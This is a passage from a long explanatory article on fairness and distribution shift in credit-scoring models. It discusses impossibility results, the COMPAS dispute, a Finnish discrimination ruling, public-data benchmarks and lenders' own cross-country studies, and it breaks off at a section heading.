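false positive rate = base-rate odds × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The base-rate odds in the target region are 3.35 times those in the source, the same constant k as before. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both regions, the false positive rate must also be 3.35 times as high in the target.

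Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that its score has predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were 1.6 times as high for black defendants. This difference accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates, and the higher true positive rate for black defendants accounts for most of the rest.

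Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They ask for calibration in each group, the same average score x for repayers in both groups, and the same average score y for defaulters. Calibrated scores add up to the number of defaulters, so for a group with base rate p

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

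In the source, x must equal 0.053 × (1 − y), and in the target, 0.176 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. Coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

### A way around the theorems

The theorems apply to a single score or a single decision. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the scores to be calibrated, and only the lender's decisions based on them to have equal error rates. A lender can meet both conditions if the features are informative enough. With these base rates and a 10% cut-off, the features must identify more than 53% of defaulters while flagging 25% of repayers. The features in the example identify 63%.

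Suppose a scoring company gives each applicant one of two default-risk scores, 2.3% or 10.6% in the source region and 7.3% or 28.3% in the target. If the company divides the applicants so that each score matches the default rate of the people who receive it, all four scores are calibrated. A lender with a 10% cut-off will then refuse 31% of repayers and 69% of defaulters in both regions.

The method works by hiding information. The target applicants with a score of 7.3% include some with a real risk of nearly 15%, while the source applicants with 10.6% include some with a risk just above 5%. A lender that builds its own model would have to ignore what it knows. But in Reich and Vijaykumar's own lending test, on applicants with different levels of education, their method raised both the lender's profit and creditworthy applicants' chances of getting a loan, compared with leaving out the sensitive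 feature.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead replace calibration with a weaker condition that is compatible with equalized odds.

### Treating equal risks equally

A single cut-off on calibrated scores applies the same standard to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that this is often the best policy if the scores are as accurate as possible. In their view, fairness is about the people near the cut-off, who have the same risk in both groups. Error rates also depend on people far from it. If 850 very safe borrowers started applying in the target region, the share of repayers refused would fall from 49% to 24%, even though the lender would still refuse the same people.

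Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the drawback of equal error rates with COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If the best cut-off for detention is 25%, as they suppose, equalising the false positive rates would require cut-offs of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper assigns the 31% to white defendants, but its conclusion that they would face too strict a standard makes sense only if the numbers are reversed. Ranking accuracy was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the difference in error rates did not come from worse predictions for black defendants.

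The next table shows the results of applying three policies to 1,000 applicants in each region. One unit of profit is the amount earned on one repaid loan, and a default costs nine units.

| Policy | Source repayers refused (of 950) | Target repayers refused (of 850) | Defaulters accepted (of 200) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected scores, 10% cut-off in both regions | 101 | 412 | 55 | 791 |
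| Most profitable policy with equal error rates | 293 | 262 | 62 | 689 |
| Old model and old cut-off in both regions | 101 | 90 | 120 | 533 |

The second policy refuses more repayers in total than the common cut-off, accepts more defaulters and earns 13% less. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the 2018 paper, finds that formal fairness rules typically lead to policies that are worse on every count than some alternative.

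But the totals don't show who gains. In the target region, 150 more repayers get loans under the second policy. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. The common cut-off is open to this objection because the 10% comes from the lender's costs and earnings.

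Calibration is also a weak protection, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. They describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants and scores people only by zip code. If black and white residents of each zip code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. But because the bank ignores income and credit history, it can still refuse creditworthy people in high-default areas.

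A lender can do the same by accident if it borrows a feature ranking that works poorly in the target. Suppose the borrowed features separate defaulters from repayers by only half a standard deviation there (a ranking accuracy of 0.64). The scores move closer to the regional average of 15%, which is above the cut-off, and the lender refuses 75% of repayers instead of 49%. In the source region, where the average is below the cut-off, equally weak features would reduce the share of repayers refused from 11% to 4%. Poor features therefore do most harm to repayers in the region with more defaults. Stronger features, with a separation of two standard deviations, would lower the shares to 8% in the source and 22% in the target.

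### Balancing the error rates

The case for equal error rates is that repayers in the target region have done nothing to deserve a higher chance of refusal, and each mistaken refusal denies one of them a loan. Chouldechova shows how the harm from such mistakes adds up when flagged people receive a heavier penalty. If the lender charged flagged applicants ten percentage points more interest instead of refusing them, repayers in the target region would pay on average 3.8 percentage points more interest than repayers in the source region.

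*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Under the common cut-off, the lender wrongly refuses about three repayers for every defaulter it accepts in the source region, and about 16 in the target. Hellman regards unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in themselves. Hellman also argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act.

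The philosopher Brian Hedden replies that even a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal error rates. In his example, people have coins marked with their chances of landing heads, and the predictor reads the marks. If one group has a different mix of coins, its error rates will differ, though nobody has been treated unfairly. According to a response on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, equal error rates aren't always necessary, but the coin example does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. Lending differs from the example because no applicant's risk is marked anywhere, and the lender's estimate depends on which features it chose to collect.

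### Refusing people because of their neighbours' defaults

A third position is that a lender should not refuse anyone because other people in the same place failed to repay. A Finnish tribunal came close to this view in a case described in AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. In 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not ask about his income. It used a score based on where he lived, his age, his sex and his first language, and would have accepted him if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

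In 2018 the tribunal ruled that this was discrimination on several grounds and banned the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company answered that it had a right to make its own overall assessment and that the ruling affected every lender that uses statistical scoring. It did not appeal. In a separate complaint about the company's age limit, the Finnish data protection authority found that the company's automated process had not considered the applicant's finances at all, according to EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The Finnish ombudsman who brought the discrimination case believed that other lenders used similar scoring, according to Equinet, a network of equality bodies. In April 2026 Finland's financial supervisor found that some lenders still had not checked their scoring criteria against equality law (FIN-FSA,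 2026).

The tribunal also held that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from their place of residence, even with statistics. That goes too far as a statistical claim, because an area's 15% default rate is some evidence about a person who lives there. The usual reply to the tribunal's broader position is that every score judges people by the records of others, since a late payment counts against an applicant only because other late payers defaulted. But people have some control over whether they pay late and very little over whether their neighbours do.

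This argument applies to the base-rate correction, which adds 1.21 to the log odds of everyone in the target region, as if living there were a feature with that weight. Among repayers in the example, the combined contribution of the individual features to the log odds has a standard deviation of 1. The lender refuses 38% of the target region's repayers solely because of where they live, since it would accept applicants with the same features in the source region. According to AlgorithmWatch, the lesson of the Finnish case is that group statistics must not outweigh individual factors. The corrected model uses each applicant's own history, but it isn't obvious that it would pass that test.

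A lender that ignored region would fit one model to both populations. With equal numbers of applicants from each, that model would produce the second policy in the table, which has equal error rates. Under a pure base-rate shift, ignoring region therefore has the same effect as balancing the error rates. The lender would overestimate everyone's risk in the source region and underestimate it in the target, and would refuse loans to 192 more repayers in the source.

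### Region as a proxy for ethnicity

Where people live is often related to their ethnicity, so a regional correction can disadvantage an ethnic group even if the model doesn't use ethnicity. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 10% of applicants in the source region and 60% in the target, and that within each region its members have the same features and default rates as everyone else. Under the common 10% cut-off, the lender refuses 43% of minority applicants who would repay across both regions, compared with 21% of other applicants who would repay. Checking each region separately would show no difference between the groups.

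*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) examined 20,000 applications to a Southern European online lender and found a similar gap in a real model that left out ethnicity. The model, a logistic regression without sensitive features, approved a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group at 67% of the rate for others. A neural network ranked borrowers more accurately, but the figure fell to 58%. Giving some training cases more weight raised the figure to 85% and reduced ranking accuracy by only 0.011. The study does not show how much of the gap came from geography.

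### Past lending and separate cut-offs

The target region's base rate may result from how lenders have treated the region. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination can cause differences in base rates, but argue that estimates of present risk can still be accurate. In lending, though, risk depends partly on the loan's terms. If the target's 15% default rate reflects high interest rates, and only 10% would have defaulted on the terms offered in the source region, a lender offering those terms should refuse 31% of repayers instead of 49%. A lender that copies the reported rate would never learn this about the people it refuses, because of selective labels.

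One response is to use separate cut-offs. The second policy in the table in effect refuses people above a 5% risk in the source and above 15% in the target. Someone with a 7% risk in the source would be refused a loan while someone with a 13% risk in the target would get one, which is hard to justify to the first applicant. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards could be worthwhile if they improve the long-run distribution of wealth, but they don't think equal error rates are a good guide to setting them.

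A lender could also raise the cut-off to 15% in the target and leave it at 10% in the source. Nobody in the source would be worse off, and the share of the target's repayers refused would fall from 49% to 31%. The lender's total profit would fall by 5%. For every 1,000 applicants in the target, about 21 more would borrow and default, which harms them as well as the lender, while 150 more would borrow and repay.

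## Experiments on public data split by region, country and year

Most of the lenders described so far were invented, and several experiments used data that researchers had resampled to make an assumption true. Public datasets that record a place or a date allow a more realistic test. A researcher trains a model on one part of the data, such as one state or one year, then tests it on unused cases from the same part and on cases from another part. The difference between the two results is the shift gap.

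The size of the shift gap depends on the measure. Many studies report accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, which changes with the base rate. A rule that accepts everyone doesn't distinguish between borrowers, but it is correct for 90% of applicants in the north, where 10% default, and 75% in the south, where 25% default, so it has a shift gap of 15 percentage points.

### LendingClub loans from 2013 and 2016

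In the experiment closest to ordinary lending, Shoeibi and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They fixed their thresholds before interpreting the results. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between the two years.

Ranking accuracy was slightly higher on the 2016 loans than on unused 2013 loans. It rose from 0.637 to 0.653 for logistic regression, and the two tree-based models also did slightly better.

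However, the predicted risks were too low. Shoeibi and colleagues sorted borrowers into ten equal groups by score and compared each group's scores with its default rate. The average difference was 0.07 to 0.08, about the same as the rise in the default rate. Covariate shift is unlikely to be the main cause, because the scores would have risen along with the defaults if borrowers had only become riskier in their recorded features.

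Changing each model's intercept, so that the average score matched the 2016 default rate, cut the calibration error by 64% to 93%. The odds correction would have worked similarly, adding 0.50 to everyone's log odds and turning a score of 10% into 15%. Both corrections need the 2016 default rate, which LendingClub could not have known when it made the loans.

Retraining would have improved the ranking only slightly. Models trained on 234,445 of the 2016 loans had a ranking accuracy 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the 2013 models when both were tested on the remaining 2016 loans. Part of that advantage may come from training on more loans.

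The individual features were less stable. Between 2013 and 2016, the ranking accuracies of single numeric features changed about 2.5 times as much as between random splits of the data. Shoeibi and colleagues had classed a ratio between two and three as moderate. With so many loans, random splits differ very little, so a change of this size might hardly affect a model but still reorder features of similar strength.

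To see what their tests could miss, they altered some of the 2016 outcomes using a rule based on credit score and debt-to-income ratio. Altering 1.5% or 4.6% of the outcomes gave no clear signal. Altering 9.2% gave a clear signal, but only for the random forests. The tests could therefore miss a real change in how these two features relate to outcomes, even if it affected nearly one borrower in twenty.

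Some of the rise in defaults may also come from which loans the file includes. The public file leaves out loans that were still running, and it doesn't give the length of each loan or the date LendingClub took the data. Borrowers who default often do so early, while good loans can run to the end of their term, so a file of finished loans can overstate the default rate for recent years. Suppose 156 of every 1,000 borrowers defaulted in each year, and that by the date of the file all the defaults from 2016 had happened but only 514 of the 844 good loans had finished. The file would then show a default rate of 23.3% for 2016.

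If the good loans that finished early resembled the others, the result would look exactly like a base-rate shift. Changing the intercept would make the model fit the file well but overstate the average risk of new applicants by about half. Shoeibi and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing loans from different months of the same year, but the results were inconclusive.

### An American model of school achievement

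The LendingClub borrowers all used one lender in one country. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, tested a much bigger move, using the 2015 results of PISA, an international school test. They trained a model on American students and applied it to students in 65 countries, 459,842 in all. The outcome coded 1 is a good one here, a science score in the top 10% of the student's own country. The base rate is therefore the same in every country, so a change in it can't explain the results.

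They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of top students the model identifies and the share of other students it leaves out. Guessing gives 50%. The American model reached 71.6% in the United States and averaged 60.2% across the countries, from 74% in Sweden to 50% in Indonesia. Its accuracy in a country correlated closely (0.86) with that country's score on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and health.

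Models trained on each country's own students did much better on average. They did no worse in poor countries than in rich ones, so achievement in poor countries was not inherently harder to predict. But the average country had about 7,000 students, including over 500 top students for a local model to learn from. The lender in the south has only about 150 defaults, so it can't expect the same advantage from local data.

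Even with the base rate fixed at 10%, a model's errors in a new country may not come from a change in what the features mean. A student with 50 books at home may be ordinary in the United States but close to the top in a poorer country, even if books and test scores are related in the same way in both countries. A model with an American cut-off would then identify too few top students in the poorer country.

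The supplementary results suggest that this happened. When the task was to find the top half of students, the American model correctly identified fewer of them in less developed countries, but it also wrongly included fewer students from the bottom half. A local cut-off could fix that part of the problem, but it couldn't fix the model's lower ranking accuracy in those countries, because changing the cut-off doesn't change the ranking.

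Li, Song and colleagues fitted a separate model in each of 53 countries and compared the weights to see which features differed in importance. Personal ambition, enjoyment of science and the number of books at home predicted high scores in the United States but mattered less in developing countries. Fear of tests predicted low scores in the United States but had no significant weight in developing countries. Eating dinner after school and using computers for scientific simulations mattered more in less developed countries. Watching television after school showed no clear pattern.

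71 features carried more weight in more developed countries, and 25 carried more weight in less developed ones. With about 200 features, chance alone would produce roughly ten such differences.

Students' attitudes and interests varied the most. The absolute correlation between a feature's weight and a country's development averaged 0.26 for attitudes, and 0.16 to 0.17 for facts about students, schools and families. With 53 countries, chance would produce an average of about 0.11. This study can't show whether lending is similar, but if it is, a lender has more reason to recheck questionnaire answers than recorded facts in a new country.

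### Income models in different American states

For years, fairness researchers relied heavily on one dataset from a 1994 US survey. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (coded 1). Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) show in *Retiring Adult* that its accuracy figures can be misleading. A standard logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. It did better for these two groups mainly because few of their members earned over $50,000, so predicting a low income was nearly always right.

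Ding and colleagues replaced the dataset with Folktables, software that builds prediction tasks from US census surveys covering every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. They trained an income model in one state and tested it in the other 49. Both accuracy and demographic parity between racial groups could change in either direction, and even a model adjusted to satisfy parity in its own state could violate it elsewhere. The formula for refusal rates predicts this when the groups' base rates change by different amounts.

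Changes over time were smaller. A national model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its parity gap had hardly changed.

They also compared one national model with separate models for each state. The parity gap in the table is the share of white people predicted to have a high income minus the share of Black people predicted to have one.

| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: parity gap | State models: accuracy | State models: parity gap |
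|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Data altered before training | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The state models were about one percentage point more accurate, a small gain given that the average state had more than 30,000 records. For a lender, this suggests that a generic scorecard can lose little accuracy on average, although the average can hide a large loss in one state.

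More data did not reduce the racial gap in the share of high earners identified. In a reconstruction of the 1994 data with about 50,000 people, a model identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. In the 2018 data, with 1.6 million people, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points.

Researchers still use Folktables. For example, *ShapShift* (2026), a paper on why a model's average prediction changes, uses 50 random pairs of Folktables' 255 state-year combinations in its experiments.

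### Why accuracy falls

Two benchmarks from 2023 seem to disagree about the cause of these losses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, built one called WhyShift. They divide a fall in accuracy into a part due to a different mix of people and a part due to different outcomes for people with the same features. They selected six real moves to illustrate different patterns:

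| Prediction task | Source and target | Larger part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | Different outcomes, by far |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | Different outcomes, by far |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | Different outcomes, by far |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | Different outcomes |
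| Severity of a road accident | California to Oregon | Different outcomes |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | Different mix of people |

The 2025 revision covers 172 pairs of populations from eight datasets, and different outcomes are the most common cause there too. For public health insurance, one likely reason is that states set some of their own eligibility rules, so the same income can qualify a person in one state but not another.

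Wang and colleagues examined why the income model performed worse in Puerto Rico than in California. Outcomes differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs, and the researchers suspected that language was involved. Adding English proficiency to the features substantially reduced the part of the performance loss due to different outcomes, and it improved the results in Puerto Rico for all 22 methods they tested. It did not significantly improve the results in South Dakota.

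The new English-proficiency feature may have worked partly as a regional correction. Most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, and a Californian model is likely to associate poor English with low income, so adding the feature may have lowered almost everyone's predicted income. The result doesn't necessarily show that the borrowed feature list left out something important.

They also added 250 cases from Puerto Rico to the training data. Cases from the group whose outcomes differed most helped more than cases chosen at random. A lender making a few trial loans in a new region could concentrate them where it most doubts the old model, but it would then have to account for this selection when estimating the region's overall default rate.

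*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the other benchmark, which has 15 tasks. The table shows how much accuracy changed for a well-tuned boosted-tree model on seven of them.

| Prediction task | Populations differ by | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer correct | School | −34.5 points |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 points |
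| Public health insurance | Disability | −14.5 points |
| Low rate of degree completion at a college | Type of college | −11.2 points |
| Voting in a presidential election | US region | −2.6 points |
| Receipt of food stamps | US region | −2.4 points |
| Income of at least $56,000 | US region | −1.3 points |

The first four tasks have the largest losses of the 15 and the largest changes in base rate. Across tasks and models, the correlation between the change in base rate and the size of the gap was about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the gap and changes in outcomes for people with the same features. They chose only tasks with a measurable gap, so the benchmark can't show how often a move does no harm.

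The disagreement is partly about definitions. When the base rate shifts, people with the same features have different outcomes, and WhyShift attributes most of the loss to that difference. In the late-payment example, the rule that accepts everyone loses 15 points of accuracy between north and south. Only about one point comes from the increase in the share of late payers from 24% to 30%. The other 14 come from higher default rates among people with the same payment record, even though only the base rate changed. The WhyShift results therefore don't show how many of these models needed new weights and how many needed only a new intercept.

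The home-equity data also show how much the choice of measure matters. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) used the same task in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* but measured ranking accuracy, which fell by 0.003 to 0.060 across this task and two others. They tested different models from those Gardner and colleagues used, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they fit the pattern at LendingClub, where ranking accuracy held up under a change that made the probabilities wrong.

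Special training methods did not solve the problem in either benchmark. Gardner and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between source and target performance mainly by doing worse in the source population, and that methods designed for changes in base rate often lowered accuracy in both populations. Their failure is not evidence against the odds correction, because it uses the target's base rate and these methods had no information about the target.

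### Whether causal features transfer better

Another idea is to use only features that cause the outcome. A late payment may predict default because both result from losing a job, and that connection could differ between regions. If the causes of default work the same way everywhere, a model that includes all of them should keep its accuracy better when it moves to a new region.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. They used published research and their own judgement to make a strict list of causal features for each task and a longer list that also included arguably causal ones. For the income task, they classed 4 of the 23 features as clearly causal and 15 as at least arguably causal.

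Models with all the features were the most accurate in every task, within the margin of error, in both the source and the target. In seven tasks, models with only the strictly causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Their accuracy held up clearly better after a move only when predicting deaths in hospital, and there the causal model also predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

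Even features that the outcome causes were useful. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, for example, so high blood pressure can help identify people with diabetes. In all five tasks that had such features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the target.

Nastl and Hardt suggest one explanation. If two regions contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best rule in one is also the best in the other, whether or not its features are causes. They also point out that a cause may not have the same effect everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

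*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) questions whether the experiment was a fair test. Several of the supposedly causal features had changed their relationship with the outcome between populations, although the idea being tested assumes that this relationship stays the same. Some of the other features were stable, so it is unsurprising that using all of them worked better. A lender still can't check which features are stable without outcomes from the target population.

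The experiment also compared short lists of features with long ones. The results suggest that a lender with enough data shouldn't drop a useful feature merely because it isn't a cause. They don't show whether causal features would be the best choice for a lender that can use only a short list because it has few local defaults.

### Tabular foundation models in new populations

Since 2025, researchers have been asking whether tabular foundation models, which are trained on many other tables beforehand, are less affected by a move. Loza and colleagues tested nine of them on the home-equity, voting and childhood lead poisoning tasks, and found that they were not especially resistant to shift. Models that did better in the source generally also did better in the target, as Gardner and colleagues had found with older methods.

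The small differences between models are not reliable. The source test for home-equity loans had only 278 cases, which gives ranking accuracy a standard error of at least 0.03. The paper is also inconsistent about which shift was the most harmful. The measured losses were largest for lead poisoning, where the populations differed by poverty level, but the change in base rate is described as the most important in one passage.

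*Beyond IID* (2026) is a broader comparison of 11 models, three of them foundation models, on 142 datasets. The foundation models did best on small datasets and when the training and test cases were a random split of the same data. They remained competitive on test cases from a later period, with up to 100,000 training rows. But older tree-based models and neural networks did better when the test cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country.

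The older models in the comparison benefited from tuning and from combining several versions, while the foundation models ran without either. The groups also included customers and other units much smaller than a region. Still, the results suggest that a foundation model is better suited to learning from a few hundred southern loans than to applying patterns from northern loans directly to the south.

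### Where public data differ from lending

The LendingClub file covers only people who received loans, so the stable ranking between 2013 and 2016 is a result only for accepted borrowers. The models might rank rejected applicants much less well.

Census data record the outcome for everyone in the sample, whereas lending data lack outcomes for applicants who were refused. Researchers also don't have to wait two years to find out what happened. But nobody receives or loses a loan because of the predictions, so census data can't show how lending decisions affect outcomes. For example, a higher interest rate can make default more likely. Ding and colleagues offer their data for testing methods, not for measuring discrimination in jobs or housing, and note that the data cover only the United States.

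Many of the features in these datasets are also weak, which limits how much accuracy a model can lose. In the Folktables task on changes of address, predicting the more common answer for everyone is right 73.6% of the time, and boosted trees reach only 75.7%. If every feature became useless in another state with the same base rate, a model that fell back on the more common answer would lose about two percentage points. Ranking accuracy in the LendingClub audit was about 0.65, so falling to chance (0.5) would have lowered it by about 0.15. A lender's model with stronger features, such as detailed repayment histories, could lose much more.

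## What lenders' own records show

Lenders seldom let outsiders study how their customers repaid, so tests on real portfolios are rare. *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, by Andreeva, Ansell and Crook, is one of the most useful. It uses records from a credit scoring consultancy on a single retail card with applicants in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. The issuer accepted 184,375 of the 312,582 people who applied between November 1998 and December 1999. An account counted as bad if it fell at least two months into arrears by November 2000.

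### One card in three countries

The issuer had recorded 38 features in Belgium, 60 in the Netherlands and 75 in Germany, but only 16 in all three. Andreeva and colleagues used these 16 to build a model for each country and a pooled model for all three, and kept 30% of the accounts for testing. They selected each country's features from the 16 with a stepwise procedure, which adds features one at a time while they still improve the fit. The table gives the resulting ranks for eight of the 16.

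| Feature | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of business | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Occupation | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Number of dependants | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Time at address | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Telephone | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Applicant's age | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Spouse's age | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Marital status | not chosen | 4 | 13 |

Eleven features appear in all three national models. Their ranking in the Belgian model has a rank correlation of −0.2 with the Dutch ranking and −0.4 with the German one, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Even the Dutch and German rankings, which have the same top feature, have a correlation of only 0.2.

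Some of this disagreement may have little to do with the countries. A stepwise procedure ranks each feature by what it adds to the others. Occupation overlaps with type of business, so type of business may have ranked low in Belgium only because occupation was already in the model. Andreeva and colleagues don't report how much the rankings vary between samples from one country, which would be the baseline for judging the differences between countries.

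The models' ranking accuracy on the test accounts differed far less than the rankings did.

| Model | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 16 shared features | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| Pooled, with an indicator for country | 0.705 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| National, 16 shared features | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| National, all features recorded there | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Using the pooled model instead of a national one lowered performance by 0.003 to 0.008. Leaving out the features that only one country recorded lowered it by 0.015 to 0.050. This second loss was largest in Germany, where the full model had 23 extra features, eight of them from a credit bureau. A German lender would therefore gain about six times as much from using its own features as from using its own weights.

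Andreeva and colleagues attribute the small loss in performance from pooling to the flat maximum effect. The effect requires the main features to be related to risk in the same direction everywhere, and they were. In all three countries, single applicants were riskier than married ones, tenants riskier than homeowners, and younger applicants riskier than older ones.

The result applies to a model that can use all the shared features. Borrowing a ranking would be riskier for a lender that could use only five features, because the Belgian and German top fives have only occupation in common. Nobody tested such short lists on this card.

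### Similar accuracy, different customers

Andreeva and colleagues also compared the decisions the models would have made. In each country, they set both the pooled and the national model to refuse as many people as had defaulted. The two models gave the same decision for 92.3% of Belgians, 94.5% of the Dutch and 94.4% of Germans.

These percentages look reassuring mainly because both models accepted most people. In Belgium, each model refused about 12% of customers, and the other model would have accepted a third of those. That share was about a fifth in the Netherlands and a quarter in Germany.

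In the study's Belgian data, people accepted only by the national model had a median age of 25, against 29 for those accepted only by the pooled model. The national-only group were more often self-employed (12% against 7%) and more often lived with their parents (36% against 26%). The pooled model favoured people who worked in industry, rented a flat or were divorced.

A single cut-off for all three countries had a larger effect. When Andreeva and colleagues set the pooled model to refuse 10% of good customers overall, it refused 7% of good customers in Belgium, 8% in Germany and 13% in the Netherlands. It also refused 46% of Dutch bad accounts but only 21% of Belgian ones. The Dutch base rate was a little higher, and the features separated Dutch customers better, so more of their scores were far from the average.

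At some cut-offs, the pooled model's apparent advantage over the national ones relies on Belgian figures that cannot be right. It appeared to catch 72 to 111 more bad accounts for the same number of good customers refused. In the Belgian figures, the national model catches 118 bad accounts among the 812 people it ranked as riskiest, and 256 among the riskiest 923. The longer list has only 111 more people, so it can't include 138 more bad accounts. In the other two countries, the national models caught slightly more bad accounts than the pooled model, by 12 and 37.

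The study is also an easy test of moving a model between countries. Among accepted customers, 11.7% defaulted in Belgium and Germany and 13.6% in the Netherlands. Moving from the Belgian rate to the Dutch rate gives k = 1.19, which raises a score of 10% to less than 12%. More importantly, the pooled model had learned from customers in each country, so no model was applied to a country missing from its training data. Andreeva and colleagues add that the three countries are economically alike and that results might differ for countries such as Ireland and Italy. They also cite a 1997 attempt at a European scorecard by Platts and Howe, which predicted less well than national models.

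*European generic scoring models using survival analysis*, Andreeva's companion paper on the same card, models when customers default as well as whether they do. Defaults peaked two months after opening in Belgium and Germany but after five months in the Netherlands. A lender that compared the countries at three months would have included the Belgian and German peaks but not the Dutch one.

One of the companion paper's models gives each country its own default rate over time but uses the same weights everywhere. This changed ranking accuracy by less than 0.002 in every country, which is unsurprising because the change is essentially a recalibration.

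### Credit unions and Brazilian banks

The tests on American credit unions, which are small lenders owned by their members, come closer to a real transfer. The generic scorecard in *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* did well at credit unions whose data had not been used to build it. The records dated from 1984 to 1988 and had incomplete credit bureau information. A follow-up, *Applicability of generic linear scoring models in the US credit-union environment* (1996), uses better data collected between 1988 and 1991 and reports that the new results confirm and strengthen the earlier ones.

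Andreeva and colleagues nevertheless list both studies among those in which customised models did better. Both descriptions can be true, because a customised model can do slightly better in every comparison. The small difference hardly mattered to many credit unions. According to the follow-up, the vast majority had not adopted scoring, because they lacked data and money, so their alternative to a generic scorecard was a loan officer's judgement.

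Yoshida, de Genaro and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on the other side in *A Novel Credit Model Risk Measure*, a working paper of Brazil's central bank. They studied loans to very small and small firms in the city of São Paulo, building one model on loans from all banks, a separate model for each of the five largest banks, and another for the rest combined. The pooled model had an indicator for each bank, so it could correct for differences in default rates, but it had to use the same weights for every bank. Comparing it with the separate models is therefore a comparison of recalibration with refitting.

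Yoshida and colleagues repeated this at ten dates between 2014 and 2018 and measured the correlation between predicted and actual default. The single-bank model had the higher correlation in 58 of 60 comparisons. The pooled model had the higher ranking accuracy in 13 of the 60, but they say these exceptions disappear when they divide the scores into finer bands.

The count of 58 is less impressive than it looks, because Yoshida and colleagues tested the models on the loans used to build them. No linear formula with the same features can have a higher correlation on one bank's loans than an ordinary regression fitted to those loans. That regression would beat a pooled model even if the banks' borrowers differed only by chance. The researchers used the lasso, whose penalty allows a few exceptions, but the comparison still favours the single-bank models.

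Some of the gains are probably real. For one bank in March 2018, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.70, and the usual adjustment for the number of features reduces that gain by only about 0.001. Ranking accuracy for the same bank rose from 0.954 to 0.968. A test on later loans would show how much of the improvement lasts.

The banks had good reason to need different weights, even within one city. In March 2017 their default rates ranged from 2.35% to 7.81% (k = 3.5). Their products also differed. At two banks, 58% of the loans were advances on money that card companies owed to the firm, while another bank made practically no such loans. By contrast, the European card was the same product in three countries. For a lender choosing a model to borrow, a matching product probably matters more than a shared border or city.

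### A score built on white borrowers only

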